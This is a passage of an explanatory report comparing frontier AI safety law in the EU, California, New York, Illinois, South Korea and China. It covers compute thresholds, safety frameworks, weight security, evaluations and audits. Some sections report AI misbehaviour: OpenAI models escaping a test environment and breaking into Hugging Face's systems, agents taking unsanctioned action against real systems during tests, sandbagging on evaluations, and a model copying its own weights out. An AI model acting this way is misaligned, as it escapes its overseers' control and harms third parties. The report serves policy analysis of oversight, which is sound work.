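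These figures count models, not legal cases. A developer may keep a model out of Europe or persuade the Commission that the model isn't among the most advanced, and one company may account for a dozen models. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP still excludes some well-known companies. Schwab and colleagues, using outside estimates of training compute, put Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below it as of July 2026.

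The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of GPAI models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. That list is a better guide to legal coverage than any outside estimate.

### Developers in other countries

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This includes offering the model to European customers through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), a download or a chatbot. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act reaches further for AI systems, covering providers and deployers outside the EU when somebody uses the system's output in the EU.

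Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The Commission considers the American company the provider of a model on the EU market, unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use there. If it has, the Canadian company takes over the provider's duties for the model.

The AI Office also intends to monitor companies from outside Europe. When it announced 38 additional staff in the summer of 2026, KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* named OpenAI and China's DeepSeek among the companies the office would monitor.

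A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a GPAI model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

South Korea requires a local representative only from larger foreign companies. Under its decree, a foreign company must appoint one if it has at least 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day.

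The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such wording, and Gluck notes that California's governor presented the law as an example for places outside the state. Illinois ties one of its duties to location. From January 2027, according to METR, a large developer cannot operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file.

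### Open weights, older models and research

The EU relaxes some rules for open-source models in its lower tier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers don't have to appoint an EU representative or prepare technical documentation for the authorities or downstream companies. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, since publishing a model's weights reveals little about either.

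Many models that companies describe as "open" don't qualify. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying, and the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires very popular services to ask for separate permission. Narrow restrictions to prevent serious harm are acceptable.

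The open-weight exemption does not apply to the upper tier, so the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model above would still have all its duties if it published the weights. The American laws have no such exemption. Under SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify and copy.

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Their providers need not retrain them or make them "unlearn" data where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gaps. The Commission applies the later date throughout a model's life, and later versions from the same training run count as the same model. A provider could therefore argue that a version it released in 2026 also has until August 2027, if it came from the same main training run as a model already on the market before 2 August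 2025.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A separate exclusion covers models that exist solely for scientific research. These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the upper tier's duties, which include assessing risks from a model's development and can require a notification before training begins. A company that never intends to sell a model has a good argument that the Act doesn't apply to it. The scope of the exclusion is much less clear when a model intended for sale causes harm during testing, and this came into dispute in 2026.

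American law has a smaller gap here. SB 53 covers a frontier developer from the start of training, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing, using and deploying a model.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

A FLOP count measures the computation used to train a model, but two models with the same count can have very different capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, new architectures and more efficient algorithms among the ways to improve capabilities without more compute.

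*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that the EU's cutoff may miss the source of reasoning models' abilities unless "computation used for its training" is read very broadly. The Commission's guidelines, published five months later, partly adopted this reading by counting the computation used for private synthetic data and all parameter updates. They still don't count the computation a finished model uses to reason for longer about a user's question.

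ESM3, a model that designs proteins, was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's upper threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk, partly because of its unusual inputs and outputs. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. ESM3 generates proteins rather than language, and the guidelines exclude comparable specialist models, such as those for weather, from that definition. The Commission would have to accept ESM3 as an exception before it could consider the risk.

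The case for compute is mostly practical. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks. Developers can also estimate it before paying for training. The Commission describes compute as "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach for now. Even *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that compute may be most useful as a first filter for models that need a closer look.

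The EU's threshold is designed as such a filter. Developers can rebut the presumption for harmless models above it, and the Commission can designate dangerous models below it. The American laws use the same kind of threshold but allow neither correction, so the objection to them is stronger. In the EU, the objection is weaker than it sounds only if the Commission uses its powers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is clearer than the other criteria.

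Governments have mostly argued about whether to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. By April the Commission had not committed to an update.

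Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If the upper tier is meant for the most advanced models of the day, 10^25 FLOP is becoming too low, and more providers should be able to rebut the presumption over time. If the aim is to cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, better algorithms are a reason to keep the threshold where it is or lower it, because the same ability takes less compute every year. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the first reading, and the Commission says the definition does not refer to a fixed level. A model could therefore leave the upper tier because its competitors had improved, even though it remained just as dangerous, unless the Commission designated it for its impact.

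## Safety frameworks and risk assessment

The main duty of the largest developers is to write and follow a safety framework of the kind companies promised in Seoul. The binding rules differ mainly in how much of the framework they prescribe. The EU's Code of Practice sets out a procedure that ends in a decision on whether to proceed, while the American laws list topics to cover and let the company decide most of the content.

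### The EU procedure, step by step

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for GPAI models with systemic risk, agree to write a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. They must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

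The framework describes a risk assessment that the company runs in full at least once before release. During development, the company also runs lighter checks, such as automated tests, at trigger points it chooses, for example each time training compute doubles.

The assessment starts with a list of risks. Four are compulsory: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, the concentration of power and "non-human welfare". For each risk on its list, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

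It then analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, such as research papers, incident records and expert interviews, testing the model, and working out how each scenario could lead to harm. Finally, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or a verbal score such as "moderate".

Next the company compares the result with acceptance criteria that it set in advance. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria are tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For biological weapons, one tier might be a model that helps trained biologists repeat published work faster, and the next a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. In the framework, the company outlines the safeguards each tier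 requires and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

The company must add a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, because tests can underestimate a model and users can bypass safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or limit access to vetted users. In the meantime, it must not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model, and it may have to restrict or withdraw one already on sale.

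After release, the company reviews the framework at least every twelve months, and earlier if, for example, a serious incident suggests that its models' risks are no longer acceptable. It has to record each time it fails to follow the framework, and why.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. But the Code does not set a common level of acceptable risk. Each company sets its own and must justify it, first in the framework and then to the AI Office for each model.

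### The American lists and South Korea's duty

Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. Six are about finding and handling risk:

- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- safeguards
- a review of both before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
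- the use of outside assessors
- risks from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight
- the response to safety incidents

The other four are technical standards, the security of model weights, internal governance, and the way the company updates the framework.

The law requires developers to describe each topic but does not define a good approach. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York requires specific tests, which leaves open how much testing is enough. METR argues that some assessment is still compulsory, at least in Illinois, because developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a model.

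The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. It covers the same ten topics, and a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Gluck thinks the difference in verb from California's law may have no practical effect. The words "in detail" probably matter more, since they give the state a better argument against a company that publishes only generalities. New York's regulator could also use its rulemaking power to require companies to submit their frameworks to it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, repeats California's list almost word for word, but the duty does not start until 2028.

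All three states require companies to review their frameworks every year. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

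The American rules give the public more information about companies' safety frameworks than the European rules do, but they give regulators less. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives a signatory's whole framework, while the signatory only has to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. None of the three state laws itself requires a company to file an unredacted framework with the state.

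South Korea's provision is much shorter. Under Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, companies with systems above the country's compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. They must also set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The article does not list specific dangers or require companies to publish a plan.

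### Which risks count, and how large they must be

| | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Making attacks or accidents significantly easier or more harmful |
| Cyberattack | Attacks with no meaningful human oversight | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those by people using a model |
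| Loss of control | The model evades its developer's or user's control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Crimes with little human involvement | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, including by deception | No separate entry; may come under the wider search for risks |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |
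| Size of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | "Significant impact" on the EU market, with no figure |

The EU and American lists look similar but differ greatly on cyberattacks. If a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in hospital networks and then directs the attack itself, the EU Code covers the case. The American clause on cyberattacks does not, because people supervised the model. The American clause on weapons has no such condition, so it does cover a model that helps a person build a bomb.

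The state laws also don't cover political disinformation campaigns, however many voters they reach. They cover fraud if the model commits it without meaningful supervision and the damage is large enough.

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply to harm a developer could foresee, so the duty to plan exists even if no one has been hurt. But the harm must come from a single incident. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would cost $2 billion, and none would reach the threshold unless a court treated the campaign as one incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage in New York, and Gluck lists the same exclusion for California. The laws also exclude risks from information that is already public in much the same form, unless the other source is also an AI model of this kind.

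The EU's test for systemic risk is vaguer. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. A company's lawyers would much prefer a numerical threshold, but without one the AI Office can cover slow or scattered harm, such as damage to elections, that American law misses. Signatories must analyse the four compulsory risks in every case, even if they argue that the harm would be small.

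### Who is responsible inside the company

SB 53 addresses internal governance in a single line, which requires the framework to cover the practices that ensure the company carries out its own processes. The New York and Illinois laws use the same wording. Illinois will go further in practice, because the outside auditors it requires from 2028 must assess a developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to implement the rules and given them enough power.

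The European Commission's chapter divides the work into four jobs: overseeing risk management, managing risks day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate and reporting to the board. A company can presume that it complies if it follows a particular model. In that model, a board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products answer for the risks these create. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring and may not also run research or products. An internal auditor or similar person checks that the work is adequate. Small companies can use simpler arrangements.

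The separation between the risk officer and the head of research is the most useful part of this arrangement, because a head of research with a launch date has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results favorably. The Code also requires the board to ensure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. It adds a duty to promote a "healthy risk culture", which is harder to check, although one suggested sign is an anonymous survey showing that staff feel able to raise concerns.

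### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and can train away its refusals. A framework that relies on those safeguards therefore gives little protection if the weights are easy to steal.

The Code requires each signatory to name the attackers it intends to keep out, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. Insiders include the model itself, if it tries to copy its own weights out of the company. The Code defines an outside group of this kind as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with good attack infrastructure but no existing access. The signatory must add any other attackers it expects, which for a leading developer would presumably include foreign intelligence services.

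Under the listed measures, companies keep a register of every device that stores model weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, limit and regularly review who has access, run background checks on staff who could read or alter the weights, and isolate models in sandboxes. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

These duties lapse when a model becomes less capable than one that anybody can download, on the reasoning that a thief would then gain little from stealing it. Each strong open-weight release therefore frees some older closed models from these duties.

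American law sets no minimum standard for securing model weights. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer, and then do what it described. Outsiders may find this hard to judge, because developers may redact text for cybersecurity reasons.

### Following the steps or keeping a promise

Two developers with equally dangerous models could make different commitments. One might promise in its framework to delay any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, while the other promises only that a committee will discuss the test results. If both find that their models can do this, and both release them the next day after the second developer's committee has met, only the first developer has broken its commitment.

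The first company has broken California law, but the second probably hasn't. Both fall short of the EU Code. The second company's framework was inadequate from the start because it had no measurable tiers and no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Signatories to the Code agree to carry out their own plans, but the Code also sets minimum requirements for what those plans contain.

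It isn't always clear what a company has promised. The first public dispute about this under SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests, which covered hacking competitions, flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered these results necessary but not sufficient to prove High capability, and called its decision a precaution. Chief executive Sam Altman was less cautious in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the first model that "hits 'high'".

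The framework bars the release of a High model without safeguards. Some safeguards stop outsiders from misusing the model, and others are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the second kind of safeguard.

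OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that this wording was ambiguous and said the system card had clarified it. The model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and the company's internal experts agreed, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

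Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the same documents. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework. If OpenAI's framework did require the safeguards, an honest misreading would not obviously be a defence. If the system card changed what the framework meant, OpenAI arguably had to publish an amended framework with its reasons for the change.

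No public ruling has settled the matter. In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute came up again in July, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported no outcome for the earlier complaint. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that models able to work alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

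Several experts thought the models might even have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but admitted that the text left room for doubt. The text refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report. Nolan's article describes the framework as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI did choose the contents voluntarily, but SB 53 has legally required the company to follow the framework since January.

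### Can companies simply promise less?

Johnston called the February allegation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. The law may even reward vague plans, because it is easier to show that a company crossed a precise threshold than that it failed to take "appropriate measures". After the dispute over the phrase "in conjunction with", a lawyer would advise clients to make fewer specific commitments.

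A company can also remove a commitment from its framework before acting against it. California doesn't require officials to approve the change or the company to adopt an equally strict replacement. Because the company has 30 days to publish a modified framework, it could arguably weaken a safeguard, release a model the following week and explain the change afterwards.

The framework must still address all ten topics, and a company that weakens it must publicly explain why, which lets journalists and competitors compare the two versions. The company also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following the framework. California's legislature presented the law mainly as a way to increase transparency, after finding that companies' voluntary reporting was inconsistent. The law serves that purpose reasonably well but gives much weaker assurance that a model is safe. Illinois's audits will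 help more with transparency than with safety assurance because, as METR notes, they check whether a company followed the required process, not whether its models are safe.

The objection also applies to the EU Code, but less strongly. A signatory can't meet the Code's requirements with general language, but it sets its own risk tiers and decides how much risk to accept. Many duties also call for "appropriate" measures. A company can meet these duties through "best practice", which the Code defines as what providers of these models accept among themselves, so the standard would fall if the whole industry relaxed. The framework and the model tests have to meet a higher standard, the "state of the art", which also takes in outside research.

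A signatory that published a framework with little detail for California would still have to give the AI Office a more detailed one. A large American developer that kept its models out of Europe would not face this second check.

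## Evaluation, outside testing and audits

A developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model first has to find out whether the model is dangerous. For example, the model could be capable of guiding a novice through making a pathogen. The developer's staff can test for this, or the developer can bring in outside specialists. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests described in its safety framework, perhaps without using the model. A government agency can also run its own tests, with or without the developer's consent.

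People often call all of these "evaluation", but they are poor substitutes for one another. A clean audit is no evidence that the model is harmless, and a model can pass an outside test even if its developer ignored half of its own framework.

### Tests by the developer

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, also requires them to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It does not specify particular tests or a pass mark.

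The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has an appendix on the tests that a signatory runs as part of its full risk assessment before release. Much of it is about weak tests that make a capable model look safe. If a tester asks a model once how to break into a hospital network and stops when it refuses, the tester learns little about what a patient criminal could get out of it. Signatories therefore must match the skill of the attackers in their own risk scenarios, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools. They must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If the case for releasing a model depends on its safeguards, testers must attack those too.

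The appendix also lists what a test team needs. Where appropriate, testers get the model's internal activations, raw outputs and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), along with the version with the fewest safeguards. Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses requests. A tester who sees only the public version may measure its refusals rather than its knowledge.

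The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. This is a recommendation, so a signatory that allowed 15 days would have to defend the choice but would not automatically be in breach.

Under the Code, a bad result delays release until the company has dealt with the risk. In the three American states, the tests and the consequences depend largely on the company's own framework.

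### Outside evaluators

Article 55 does not require anyone outside the company to test a model. CSIS notes that the AI Act treats outside evaluation as a valuable option, while the Code makes it a commitment. Signatories must appoint independent evaluators in addition to their own testers, and give them adequate access, information and time on the same terms as those testers. METR reads the Code as calling for another round of evaluation at least every six months for a company's most capable models.

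The evaluators need expertise in the risk and sound information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The company must not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without permission. Otherwise it could collect the test questions and train its next model to do well on them.

A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on Sonnet, it need not repeat the whole process for Sonnet.

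The smaller model must not create a materially different route to harm, and the company must know of no feature that makes it materially riskier. The smaller model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that add no material risk. A reference model has normally been through the full assessment, but one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also qualify, even if no outsider tested it. This exception probably leaves only a small loophole, because a new flagship will nearly always score higher on the benchmarks than a model from early 2025 and so fail the comparison.

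The Code also excuses a signatory from outside testing if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The search has to start early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then treat the missing tests as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is more worrying because few groups can test for risks like loss of control, and all the developers want the same ones.

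Some observers apply the Code's terms to companies that never accepted them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) used them as a standard for outside testing of eight companies' leading models, including Meta's Llama 4 and three Chinese models.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, California and New York require it only to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing it. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Illinois has the same rule for release reports but also requires a yearly audit.

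### Illinois's yearly audits

California and New York both considered making large developers hire outside reviewers but dropped the requirement, while Illinois kept its version. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally included the requirement but lost it after fierce opposition. California added one to its bill in July 2025 and removed it from the final text.

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. METR describes the audit as covering only whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework and issued the required reports with each release, although CSIS groups it with third-party evaluation of models.

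The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have no financial interest in the developer. The fee can't depend on the findings, although the developer hires the auditor. The developer must provide whatever the audit reasonably requires, but it may insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises, make no copies and sign confidentiality agreements.

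In the report, the auditor states whether the company has substantially complied, and explains any material departures and how to correct them. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who may ask for access to the full text.

An unfavorable audit report gives the attorney general a signed finding that the company departed from its own framework, but it doesn't stop a release. Failing to get an audit is itself a violation.

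The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates what an audit could add. The public had OpenAI's reading of its framework and the critics' reading, but no independent one. An auditor would have had to decide in writing whether the framework required the missing safeguards, but would not have had to assess the model's hacking ability.

The EU Code has no comparable audit requirement. Signatories assess their own adherence to their frameworks, and they need regular outside security reviews only if they lack in-house expertise. The AI Act's conformity assessments are a separate procedure for high-risk systems.

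### China's assessment before public release

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. They can do the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it, and they submit the results through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, a service cannot launch to the public unless it passes this process.

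China's cybersecurity standards committee published technical requirements for the assessment in 2024, and these set a pass mark, which is rare in this field. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The questions are mostly about content, including political content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. The percentages therefore measure how the service answers the public and are a much weaker guide to what an expert could extract from the underlying model.

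### The Commission's own evaluations

The EU lets its regulator test models but does not make developers wait for approval. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has requested from the provider is not enough to judge compliance. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, it first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may start with a structured dialogue about the provider's own tests and safeguards.

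Article 92 mentions access through an API and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, goes much further. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and set minimum speeds so that slow connections don't prevent testing.

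The provider may have to switch off logging of the testers' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise it could read the logs, learn what the regulator suspects, and fix that one weakness before the tests end.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It can recruit them through open calls, keep a standing list, or pick members of the scientific panel directly. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them. A provider can object to an expert because of such ties but has no say in choosing one.

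If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the European Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access can be fined. These consequences are stronger than any an outside evaluator or auditor can impose, but they follow only if the AI Office decides to evaluate the model.

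### Voluntary testing in the United States

According to CSIS, the White House briefly explored the stricter step of government review before release in 2026. This followed Anthropic's decision in April to restrict the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible executive order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe".

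The order that followed in June created a voluntary framework under which participating companies give the federal government access to their models before deployment. Alongside it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) extended its testing agreements from two developers to five. CAISI tests the models' capabilities and assesses their implications for national security. The framework gives the government no power to block a release, even if the test results are alarming.

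On 12 June, the US government issued a compulsory export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. The government could therefore restrict a model it was worried about, but it still depended on the developer's cooperation to test one.

The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Check | Required by | When | Access | After a bad result |
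|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | AI Act, Article 55, with details in the Code | Under the Code, before release and again later | Internals and least-guarded version, as appropriate | Under the Code, no release until the risk is acceptable |
| Outside evaluators | The Code, with exceptions; the three US states require only disclosure | Under the Code, as part of the full assessment | Same terms as the developer's testers | The company weighs the result in its own decision |
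| Audit of procedures | Illinois | Yearly from 2028 | Materials the audit reasonably needs | Published finding; possible penalties for breaking the framework |
| China's security assessment | Interim Measures, Article 17 | Before public launch | The company's assessment and filing go to the authorities | No public launch |
| Commission's evaluation | AI Act, Article 92, if the AI Office chooses | At any time the grounds exist | Up to weights, code and employee-level access | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
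| CAISI's tests | No law; agreements with companies | Before release | As agreed | No automatic legal consequence |

### A study of twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments go as far as the EU. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, ranging from the United Kingdom and Japan to Kenya and Peru. They read the original texts of 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, up to 30 July 2026, and recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Language models helped extract most of the provisions, researchers checked each one against the source, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

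Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, were in binding law. The share was lower for evaluation, which 16 jurisdictions covered in 136 provisions, only six of them binding. Self-assessment appeared in 90 provisions and independent third parties in 30, with some overlap. Most texts named a type of test without defining what would count as passing. Only two mentioned tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do and are the most relevant tests for the case of a novice working with a pathogen.

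According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the body of the paper lists Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as one. This is probably because Article 30 requires companies offering high-impact AI to make an effort to obtain certification beforehand, a duty that is formally binding but hard to breach. If so, the abstract is more accurate. The study did not cover the United States or China, so its conclusion is compatible with China's filing system.

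Eleven of the jurisdictions have a government testing body, but only the European AI Office has power over developers and can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards hold, but it has no statutory mandate and relies on companies to submit their models. Japan sets requirements through government purchasing. Under a 2026 guideline, companies that supply generative AI to the state must pass checks before release and again after a major model update, but other companies don't have to.

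These counts are a rough guide. The researchers chose the sample deliberately rather than at random, and they based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete. A single line of advice can also count the same as a detailed duty. Still, the World Internet Conference found a similar imbalance when it used a different method to study 24 countries. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation and verification.

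### Should outside testing be compulsory?

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, argues that companies should not "grade their own homework". A developer with a launch date decides what to test, how thoroughly to test it and when to stop, and it can make each choice in its own favour without lying. An outsider with good access can repeat the tests or try something the company missed. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, also proposed third-party evaluations.

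Companies objected that the Code's requirement for outside testing went beyond the AI Act. This is a fair reading of Article 55, which does not refer to outsiders, but it has little bearing on whether outside tests make models safer.

The practical objections to outside testing deserve more attention. Each outsider given access to a model's internals, or to a version without refusals, adds to the risk that the model will be leaked or stolen. The Code acknowledges this security risk by telling signatories to consider it and protect the tests accordingly. Twenty business days, about a month, is also a long time for a company whose competitors are about to release a similar model.

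Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. More testers would mean more test environments that could be set up badly. But developers and a government institute ran these tests, so the events support strict containment more than they support excluding outside testers.

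The lack of an agreed standard for frontier models to pass is a harder problem. China could set percentages for unacceptable answers because its officials had already decided which answers were unacceptable. No government has a comparable figure for how much help a model may give with a pathogen. Without a standard, a company could meet a testing requirement by commissioning an easy test and publishing the good result. The Code reduces this risk by requiring state-of-the-art methods and adequate access, but the company still makes the final judgement about the results.

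An evaluator that relies on developers for access and work has a reason to be lenient, even if no one asks it to be. Illinois partly addresses this by not letting the auditor's fee depend on its findings. The Commission can avoid the problem more fully by appointing its own experts, but it will need enough experts to do this, and it has no duty to test every new model.

From 2028, a large developer that has signed the Code and is subject to Illinois law will need outside evaluators to test its models and separate outside auditors to check that it followed its framework. A large developer under the same law that has not signed the Code will need only the audit, unless the AI Office decides to test its model.

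## What must be disclosed, and to whom

Test results are of little use outside the company unless the developer has to share them. The American state laws require large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers send a fuller account to the AI Office but often don't have to make it public. People who come across AI output usually get only a notice or a label.

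### Reports at each release

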